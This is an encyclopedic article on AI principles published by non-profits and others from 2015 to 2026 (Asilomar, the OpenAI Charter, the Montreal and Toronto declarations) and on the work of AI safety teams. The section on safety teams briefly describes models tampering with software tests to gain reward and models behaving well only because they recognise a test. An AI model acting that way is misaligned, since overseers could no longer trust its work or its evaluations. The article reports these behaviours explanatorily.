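# Non-profit AI principles and the rise of AI safety teams, 2015 to 2026

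## What AI principles and safety teams are

AI principles are published lists of statements on how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. They are not legally binding in themselves. AI safety teams are named groups whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Most of these lists and teams date from 2015 or later. Non-profit institutes, professional societies and research organisations wrote many of the lists. Developers, governments and independent organisations set up the teams, and created more of them as AI models grew more capable.

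Anyone can write a list of principles at little cost, but a safety team needs salaries, computers and access to a model, all of which somebody has to grant. The useful evidence about a list is therefore whether anyone changed their conduct because of it. For a team, it is what its members found and whether the people in charge of the model acted on it.

### Principles, law, standards and company policies

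Zeng, Lu and Huangfu gathered 27 sets of principles for *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018). They included texts that set out their points item by item and express the proposers' values, and left out technical standards. Lawyers class such texts as a kind of soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, defines soft law as any programme that creates substantial expectations which the government cannot directly enforce. Their university's database holds 634 such programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. According to OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, 158 of them are sets of principles, 60 are standards, and more than half are recommendations or strategies. Only 20 of the 634 date from before 2015.

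Law differs from a list of principles because a regulator or court can act on it, and because changing it takes a formal procedure, whereas the drafter of a list of principles can quickly reword it. For example, before the European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 16 June to simplify how the European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes effect, it had to reach an agreement with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

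A technical standard sets requirements specific enough for an organisation to build its procedures around them. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers how an organisation assesses the risks of AI, monitors its AI systems and improves its procedures over time. Adopting it is voluntary, as with every ISO standard, according to *ISO standards* by IEEE, a professional society of engineers. But a law can give a voluntary standard legal effect. In the EU, according to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission requests a standard from a recognised body, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Manufacturers who rely on that standard then automatically count as complying with the corresponding law, which EU lawyers call "presumption of conformity". This process was still under way for the AI Act in mid-2026. Danish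 Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that member states had approved the first supporting standard, on quality management, while others were still in public consultation.

A company policy binds a company's employees, and management can enforce or drop it. A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a company policy. Google published a list called "AI principles", but the OECD article counts it among the 18% of programmes meant only for the organisation that adopted them. Safety frameworks, in which developers tie precautions to a model's measured abilities, are also company policies.

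These categories overlap. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines from 2019. This is good evidence that principles can become law, but weaker evidence for the influence of non-profits, because the European Commission appointed the group that wrote the guidelines.

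A 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, included in *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much weight each kind of document carries. Business leaders reported that laws had influenced their decisions on responsible AI most often, followed by standards and then principles. The EU's data protection law came first, at 60%, followed by the AI Act at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36%, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, at 33%. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached 16%, down from 21% a year earlier. The OECD's list, which governments wrote, was the only set of principles among the options, so the survey doesn't measure the influence of any non-profit's list. Managers who follow the AI Act may also be applying earlier principles without knowing it.

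### The non-profit drafters

Non-profits wrote a minority of the lists of AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents, of which private companies produced 19 and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions produced nine, non-profit organisations seven and professional societies seven. Together, these last three groups produced 23, a little over a quarter.

The organizations that draft AI principles have different purposes. An advocacy institute tries to change what others do. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, says its mission is to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks", and Built In's *Future of Life Institute* lists its methods as grantmaking, educational outreach and policy advocacy. A professional society addresses its own members first, and has some influence over them because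 they value membership. IEEE, the largest such society in technology according to *Ethics of AI* (2021), issued *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations for engineers. Research institutions also write principles. The Université de Montréal's 2017 declaration covers the well-being of "all sentient creatures", a phrase that Zeng and colleagues single out as unique to it.

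The term "non-profit" needs some care when applied to an industry-funded consortium such as the Partnership on AI, founded in 2016. Companies and non-profit organisations must hold equal numbers of seats on its board. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the board began with six of each, and the company seats went to Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The Partnership states on its website that the same six companies supplied its original multi-year grants, and that it treats corporate money as general support which no donor can earmark. It is hard to establish from the bylaws whether this early funding shaped what the consortium wrote.

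It is also hard to separate the organizations that draft principles from those that develop AI. In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) described itself as "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company", but it later became a frontier developer, a company that trains models among the most capable of their time. Zeng and colleagues had trouble classifying it in 2018. They listed the OpenAI Charter under industry and noted the non-profit self-description in a footnote. Their non-profit group also includes the Information Technology Industry Council, which, as its name indicates, represents the industry. A count of "non-profit principles" therefore depends a good deal on how such organizations are classified.

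### Five questions for reading a document

A statement about AI can commit its signatories to a great deal or to almost nothing, whoever wrote it, and its tone doesn't show which. To distinguish such statements, we can use a method from *A Grammar of Institutions*, in which the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom sorted statements that guide people's conduct into rules, norms and shared strategies according to their grammatical parts. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015), which used the method to study groups that restore woodland around Chicago, lists five parts: who must act; whether they must, may or should; what they are to do; under which conditions; and what happens if they don't comply (the "or else"). A rule has all five parts, while a norm has all but the "or else".

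Their examples come from Ostrom. A ban on villagers letting their animals trample the irrigation channels is a rule, because the owner pays a fine if it is broken. A requirement to clean up your own mess after using the microwave is a norm, however firmly someone words it, because it sets no penalty. Ostrom counts a penalty only if people have agreed on it collectively, there is some provision for monitoring violations, and someone is in a position to impose it.

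For documents on AI it helps to merge the "must" with the action and to give monitoring a place of its own. That leaves five questions:

1. Whom does the document address?
2. What does it require of them?
3. What triggers the requirement?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

A hypothetical principle might read, "Developers of advanced AI should test their systems for dangerous capabilities before release." Most developers could sign it without changing anything. A consortium might adopt a stricter version: "A member company whose model scores above an agreed mark on a biology test must let an outside laboratory examine the model before any customer uses it. The laboratory reports to the board, which expels a member that skips the examination."

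| Question | First version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | "Developers of advanced AI", with no line between advanced and ordinary | Member companies |
| What does it require? | Testing by any method | Examination by an outside laboratory |
| What triggers it? | "Release", which may or may not include use inside the company | A score above the agreed mark, with customers about to gain access |
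| Who checks? | Nobody | The laboratory, which reports to the board |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing beyond criticism | Expulsion |

In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the first version is a norm and the stricter one is a rule, although no government backs either. Even the stricter version does not apply to developers outside the consortium, and a member whose model fails the examination badly may still release the model, because the text requires the examination but attaches no consequence to the result. The questions are most useful for finding such gaps.

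Of the 84 AI ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues read, 13 name no audience and 24 address only people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its members or employees. The same study found it unclear who should enforce ethical oversight of AI. Gutierrez and Marchant found that about 30% of the 634 programmes they reviewed publicly mention a mechanism of enforcement or implementation. That figure overstates enforcement, because it includes staff training and the appointment of an internal "champion", neither of which is a penalty. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) names lost reputation and restricted membership of professional bodies as the likely consequences of a breach. An advocacy institute has no membership to restrict, so it can do little about a breach except publicise it.

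The five questions focus on the party who owes a duty, so a document can answer all of them and still give nothing to the person affected. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, start from that person instead and ask who is affected, what harm anyone tracks, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the decision. They read 49 governance documents from 19 US states and looked most closely at North Carolina. Its Responsible Use Framework directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect but disclaims any enforceable right, so a resident who never receives a notice cannot use the framework to demand one. Principles that promise "transparency" deserve the same scrutiny about who receives the information and what that person may then do.

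### What safety teams do

Most organisations that use AI have no safety team in the sense meant here. In the Stanford HAI survey, primary responsibility for AI governance most often fell to information security (21%), followed by risk and compliance (19%) and dedicated AI governance roles (17%). Those people manage the use of AI, very often of models that another company built. Safety teams work on the models themselves, and their work falls into four main kinds.

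Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can observe, and the model may learn to get the reward in a way they didn't intend. In a typical task, researchers reward a model for passing software tests, then search its output for cases where it tampered with the tests instead of fixing the software.

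Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could help a malicious person do, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An evaluator might place a model in a sealed-off copy of a company's network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets without human help. If the model does poorly, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have failed to draw it out.

Safeguards limit the harm from a model that people are already using. They restrict access to the model's dangerous abilities without removing them. For example, a safety team may build a classifier, a smaller program that reads each request and blocks any that ask for instructions for a nerve agent. The team then adjusts the classifier until it stops blocking chemistry students' legitimate questions.

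Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. A network computes with very large quantities of numbers that no programmer chose, so working out what they mean is a research problem. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model states something false, then suppress that pattern and see whether the answer changes.

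The four kinds depend on one another. Safeguards staff use evaluation results to judge which requests matter most. Interpretability offers one possible way to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, in which case its good behaviour proves little. The number of papers on security and safety at six leading AI conferences rose from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That count leaves out much of the work safety teams do for their employers, which is never published.

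### The advances behind the teams

"The past five years" means December 2021 to December 2026. Two of the advances most important to the history of AI principles and safety teams came earlier.

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, defeated a world champion at the board game Go, a result that Fortune (2016) recalled when the Partnership on AI was announced that September.
- 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many written tasks from a few examples in the prompt.
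- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a conversational model in front of the general public.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, markedly stronger than its predecessors on professional and academic examinations.
- 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.
- 2025 and 2026: Developers released autonomous agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing software or operating websites with little supervision.

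## The first non-profit principles, 2015 to 2018

Three non-profit organisations published lists of AI principles between 2016 and 2018. The Partnership on AI issued eight tenets for its members. The Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives together at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on 23 principles for the whole field. OpenAI, which had no for-profit arm until 2019, wrote a charter for itself. The charter makes the most specific promise in any of these lists, but OpenAI alone decides when the promise applies.

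### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in late September 2016, six months after AlphaGo's victory. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, justified it by pointing to the "tremendous advances" of "the past five years", according to ITPro's *Tech giants form ‘ethical AI’ supergroup*. Later drafters gave the same reason for their own lists of AI principles. Apple and OpenAI did not take part at first, but Apple had joined by May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society (2017) announced its own membership and listed Apple as a founder.

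R&D World reported that the new non-profit would not lobby. The companies could still lobby separately because they kept their own lobbyists, as Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) pointed out. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the two interim co-chairs, thought the Partnership's research might still help regulators identify where rules were appropriate.

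The companies published the tenets in the same week, before they had filled the non-corporate half of the board. They promised in their press release, which Future of Life Institute's *Partnership on AI* quoted, to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics later. So the non-profits appear to have joined an organisation whose principles the companies had already chosen.

Members of the Partnership on AI "endeavor to uphold" its *Tenets*, and most of the commitments in it are worded just as cautiously. Members will "seek to" ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, they "strive" for a culture of cooperation, and they "believe" it is important that people can understand how AI systems operate. Such commitments are hard to breach, because a company that sells a system nobody can explain may still believe that explanations are important. Members also believe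 that AI research should be accountable to "a broad range of stakeholders", but the tenets give stakeholders no way to hold a company to account. They guarantee representation only to the business community.

The sixth tenet goes further. Members oppose AI that would breach human rights or international conventions, and they promote protective measures and technology that "do no harm", an idea that Xconomy traced to the Hippocratic oath. Human rights conventions exist independently of the Partnership, so an outsider could at least check a member's sales against them. But under the tenets, nobody is responsible for deciding whether a product, such as a face recognition system that a member sells to a police force, violates them.

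The Partnership on AI has kept its list of tenets. *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) credits the organization's community with helping it to "uphold the tenets that guide us". But members have little reason to revise tenets that are so easy to comply with.

### How the Asilomar principles came about

The Asilomar principles grew out of a conference on AI that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in 2015. That year the Institute also issued an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. The Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatories for the letter, but it concerned research priorities and set no standards of conduct. The Institute held its second conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The organisers wanted to find out whether people working on AI shared any vision for the technology.

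The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed the Asilomar principles. They read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and used the overlaps to reduce it to a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

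Such a high threshold favours wording that people with different opinions can all accept. Under principle 19, for instance, we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two signatories supported this for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle "bothers me", he said, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he worried far more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he thought we should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that.

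Principles on catastrophic risk and self-improving AI also passed the threshold, so at least nine in ten of those present were willing to support a text that treats such risks as serious.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. Principles 1 to 5, on research issues, include research funding and relations with policymakers. Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, range from personal privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. Principles 19 to 23, on longer-term issues, concern AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017, including superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks.

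Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the invitation-only meeting behind the 2017 AI principles let AI developers set the terms of public debate about AI. They compare it with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where about 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists worked out how to resume experiments that had alarmed the public. The 1975 recommendations had the backing of a research funder, which the AI principles lacked. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines for its research funding, so biologists who wanted grants had a reason to follow them.

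Blue and Hogan also say the 2017 conference was concerned with ways to circumvent regulation. Their evidence is weak, because the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. Their criticism of vague or incomplete wording is better supported. Principle 12, for example, gives people the right to control the data they generate but does not cover data that others collect about them.

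### Four Asilomar principles in detail

Principles 5, 16, 21 and 22 deal with the dangers that later worried safety teams most. The table applies the first three of the five reading questions to them. For all four, the answers to the other two questions are that nobody checks compliance and that a breach leads to criticism at most.

| Principle | Whom does it address? | What does it require? | What triggers it? |
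|---|---|---|---|
| 5, race avoidance | "Teams developing AI systems" | Active cooperation "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Nothing; it always applies |
| 16, human control | "Humans" | Choosing "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" | A decision that people could delegate |
| 21, risks | Nobody in particular | Planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" | Any risk from AI, especially a catastrophic one |
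| 22, recursive self-improvement | Nobody in particular | "Strict safety and control measures" | A system "designed to" improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth |

Principle 5 makes clear who should follow it, but a team cannot comply with it alone. Suppose one laboratory proposes that everyone run a certain safety test before release, and its main rival refuses. The rival can reply that it cooperates in other ways, perhaps by publishing its safety research. The first laboratory must then decide whether to run the test anyway and fall behind. This is the most important decision in a race, and principle 5 gives no guidance on it. The principle also relies on "safety standards" without specifying any.

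A company can satisfy Principle 16 by choosing to delegate decisions to an AI system, so the principle doesn't guarantee that people will stay in charge. A bank that hands all its loan decisions to an AI system complies because its managers made that choice, even though the applicants had no say. A developer that decides to let AI agents run its research unsupervised also complies. The principle doesn't require anyone to keep the ability to take a decision back, which is arguably the main thing people want from human control.

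Under principle 21, the effort required depends on a risk's expected impact, which can be read as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Two developers might agree that a certain accident would kill a million people, but one might put its probability at one in ten and the other at one in a million. The expected number of deaths would then be 100,000 for the first developer and one for the second, so the first must make 100,000 times as much effort, and both can comply in good faith. Since the principle doesn't assign the job of estimating the risk to anyone else, a developer that wants to do little can justify it with a low estimate.

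Principle 22 comes closest to something an engineer could apply, because it covers only a certain type of system. But it is unclear which systems count as "designed" to improve themselves. If a company trains a model to write software, and its engineers then use that model to build a better one, the first model contributes to a cycle of improvement although nobody designed it to improve itself. The principle could be read as requiring strict control measures for that model or as not covering it at all.

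Only three of the 23 principles, numbers 13, 21 and 22, contain the word "must". Principle 13 protects people's liberty when others apply AI to personal data. The drafters did not specify who has to act in any of the three. Where they did name someone, as in principle 5, they wrote "should". Attendees may have found a strict duty easier to support when it fell on nobody in particular, though this is a guess.

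In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". The Institute never presented them as rules. They attracted wide support, and 5,720 people have signed them, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, though an individual's signature does not commit that person's employer.

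### California's resolutions

Politicians also supported the principles. In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution endorsing them. The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), which lists 73 sponsors. The next day, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that California had "unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the Institute's principles.

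ACR 215 was "legislation" only in a loose sense. It was a concurrent resolution, which both houses approve to request action or state a position. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, such a resolution does not have the force of law and does not go to the governor. It usually concerns the legislature's own business, such as adopting the joint rules of the two houses, according to the California Secretary of State's *Action Codes*. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expressed support for the principles "as guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy on it. The resolution gave developers in California no new duties and left legislators free to ignore the principles in later bills. The Institute conceded in its announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

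In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August. Nine days later the Senate referred it to its judiciary committee, and it went no further. The legislative record lists California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) as failed.

The unopposed votes on the 2023 resolution are weak evidence of support, because the papers on it suggest that little was at stake. *ACR 96* (2023), the analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which examined the resolution, records no organisation for or against it. The resolution required action only from the Assembly's chief clerk, who had to send copies to Hoover. Three months after the release of GPT-4, its opening passage gave automated trading and "learning games from scratch" as examples of recent progress and did not mention chatbots.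 The committee's staff described the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing before corporate profits, although none of the 23 principles contains the word "profit".

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 to set out how it would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its commitments fall under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Under long-term safety, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but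 a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This addresses the same problem as Asilomar principle 5, but more specifically. OpenAI names itself as the party that will give way, and it gives a probability and a time period for the trigger.

But the promise applies only if the other project has the right values, takes safety seriously, is close to success, and is ahead of OpenAI. The Charter gives nobody outside OpenAI a part in judging whether these conditions are met. If a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI put its own chance at 65%, OpenAI could argue that the rival would not get there "before we do" and keep competing. The promise does not apply to a reckless rival. OpenAI would have good reason not to assist such a project, but the promise therefore does nothing about the most dangerous kind of race.

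The section on technical leadership also works against the commitment to step aside, since a laboratory that stays ahead never has to do so. OpenAI argued there that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as a way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, and all shareholders now own conventional stock.

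It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could include a pause, and it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead, when the Charter's promise cannot apply. However, this is a prediction, and Altman states no condition that would start such a period.

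Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month, however, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise to step aside.

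OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), turned from the organisation's own conduct to standards that developers would share. OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond successive levels of capability. In a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh on the demand for safeguards, because a developer could fail to demonstrate them. It is a fair criticism of evolving limits, unless somebody settles in advance who may change them.

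### How OpenAI's mission changed

OpenAI has also rewritten its mission several times. A US non-profit must describe its mission in an annual tax return, Form 990. The description has legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, explains. Willison compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

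| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it previously wanted to help the world build it |
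| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence, that the mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), the return with the one-sentence mission, on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the restructuring. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profits above safety. Gioino (2026) reported his criticism in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* and wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but OpenAI added that word only in 2022. The title is also wrong, since there were six wordings and therefore five changes. Ebrahim's concern does not depend on the word "safely", because every return up to 2023 contained a reference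 to "safe AI technology" and the phrase about financial return. The 2024 return dropped both from the mission.

OpenAI (2024) gave its explanation in December 2024, before that return. It wrote that it had rephrased its mission in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, "to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. It had planned to do this "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Gioino presents the passage as OpenAI's comment on the changes in its filings, but OpenAI doesn't explain there why it kept the older mission in its returns for another five tax years and then dropped it.

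The Charter complicates Ebrahim's reading. It already contained the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, so OpenAI did not invent the short version for its new investors. But the Charter immediately follows that sentence with a commitment to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI", while the mission in the 2024 return is only one sentence long.

That sentence has mattered more since the restructuring of 28 October 2025, when the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has to advance a stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation and the Group have the same mission. The Foundation holds 26% of the Group's shares, a stake that Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. It also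 appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so its control doesn't depend on its shareholding, although Gioino treats the other 74% as control that it gave up. A better reason to doubt the Foundation's control is that all but one of its eight directors, who included Altman and Taylor, the chair, also joined the Group's board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring proceed. The most important, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) by critics at Not For Private Gain, is that the Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Claims Journal (2026) also lists a safety committee of the Foundation's board, whose authority could include halting a product's release.

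Unlike the Charter's commitments, these promises are made to an outside party. But the duty is to consider only the mission, and the mission statement no longer mentions safety, which is why Ebrahim expects it to be hard to hold the boards accountable. A director who wanted to delay a risky model could cite the mission and argue that AGI cannot benefit all of humanity if it harms people, while a colleague who wanted to release it could cite the same mission and argue that every month of delay deprives humanity of the benefits.

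## The spread of ethics guidelines and the evidence on their effect, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2019, universities, human rights groups, engineers and research institutes published dozens more lists of AI principles. The lists share many headings, such as transparency and fairness, but the drafters often meant different things by them. There is little evidence that any list changed how developers work. The lists' influence on later official documents, including the ethics guidelines behind the EU's AI Act, is easier to trace.

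### Two documents written through consultation

The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a draft from November 2017. More than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders discussed AI at 15 workshops over three months, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. The consultation seems to have changed the text. According to the university's website, the draft had seven core values and the final version has ten principles, with solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability among the additions.

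The Montreal Declaration's most distinctive commitment is that AI must allow the well-being of "all sentient beings", including animals, to grow. It also says that AI must not become a source of "ill-being", so a farm that uses AI to fit more hens into a shed might breach the declaration even if it complied with guidelines that concern only people. But the declaration makes an exception where AI allows "us" to achieve greater well-being than we otherwise could, and it does not specify whether "us" includes animals.

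The drafters also thought it "prudent to restrict open access" to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. As with Asilomar principle 21, they did not say who should estimate the probability.

The principle on responsibility has a more serious gap. Under it, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. But it is also "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used a reliable system if it causes harm when used as intended. If such a system misdiagnosed a patient, the patient would have nobody to hold responsible.

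The drafters did not see the Declaration as a substitute for law. One of them told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that ethical principles should come first, followed by standards, regulations and legislation.

The engineers' society IEEE consulted more widely still. Over one hundred experts wrote the first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* and invited public comments. The 294-page "first edition" of 2019 took three years and involved thousands of experts, according to Tech Monitor. The most distinctive of its eight general principles is that those who create AI systems "shall" adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion". Companies usually measure success by profit or use. IEEE wanted them to measure psychological, social and environmental effects as well, so a video service whose recommendations increased viewing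 time but ruined people's sleep would count as at least a partial failure. However, the word "a" allows a company to make profit another primary criterion.

*Ethically Aligned Design* uses "shall", the word for requirements in technical standards, but it is not a standard. Its opening pages contain a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. Some of its demands, such as guarding against "all potential misuses and risks", are impossible to meet in full. But the same initiative also led to the P7000 series of standards projects and a certification programme.

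The first edition has no chapters on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence or on autonomous weapons. Committees were working on both, but IEEE left them out "for timing reasons". As a result, one of the longest documents of the period contains little about the dangers that later worried safety teams most.

### Rights and prohibitions

Amnesty International and Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, based the Toronto Declaration on existing human rights law. One of their main aims was to show that this law is relevant to machine learning, according to Toronto Declaration's *Human rights and AI*. RightsCon, the conference where they launched the declaration, reported that they led a committee of activists and academics and that more than 30 experts worked on the text together at a meeting on 15 May 2018. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation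 endorsed the declaration at the launch.

The most distinctive commitment in Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) is that a company should not deploy a system in a context where the risk of discrimination is "too high or impossible to mitigate". Developers should also submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent audits. Governments should avoid systems that nobody can scrutinise and should never use them in high-risk contexts. They should also provide victims with effective remedies, which can include compensation and sanctions against those responsible.

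The Declaration covers checks and the consequences of a breach, which most lists of the time neglected, but it is much firmer with governments than with companies. Amnesty International and its partners wrote that states have "obligations" under human rights law, whereas companies have a "responsibility". A bank that wants to use a discriminatory lending system would assess the risk itself, and the Declaration sets no penalty if the bank understates it. The Declaration acknowledges this weakness and calls on governments to pass binding laws.

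The Public Voice, a coalition founded by the US privacy group EPIC, also wanted its principles to become law. Its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists 12 short rights, obligations and prohibitions. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the guidelines by their release in Brussels that October, according to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018). Three days later, EPIC (2018) submitted them to the US government for its strategic plan on AI.

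The final and most distinctive guideline requires an institution to terminate an AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The Public Voice called this "the ultimate statement of accountability" in its explanatory memorandum. In an earlier draft, which is on EPIC's website, the duty arose if the institution "will lose control of the system", so it could apply while the institution was still able to act. The final wording is weaker in this respect because the duty begins only once control has gone, when the institution may be unable to terminate the system. Its one advantage is that a loss of control that has already happened is harder to dispute than a prediction of one.

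The guidelines also bar national governments from giving their citizens or residents a "general-purpose score". The Public Voice left companies out of the ban because competition and regulation might restrain private scoring, but nothing similar would restrain a government.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. The academy is a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, according to Packt Hub, so it is not independent of government. Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance took part in the launch. The alliance included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

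Most of the 15 principles resemble those on Western lists. The exception is "long-term planning", which calls for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Asilomar had covered the same subject, but few other lists did. Yi Zeng, who led the drafting, had recently reviewed 27 lists with colleagues and criticised most of them for leaving such systems out. The principle encourages research and consideration of "strategic designs", but it does not restrict the development of any system.

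Within a month, a national committee of experts published its own governance principles, which also call for research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) contains a translation. Chinese academics seem to have paid more attention to the national list. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined 110 Chinese publications that referred to ethical guidelines. The national principles appeared in 21 of them, and the Beijing principles in fewer. The EU's ethics guidelines appeared in 40, and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, appeared in 37. These citations suggest that an official list can quickly draw attention away from one published by a research institute, but they don't show what Chinese developers do.

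### How far the lists agree

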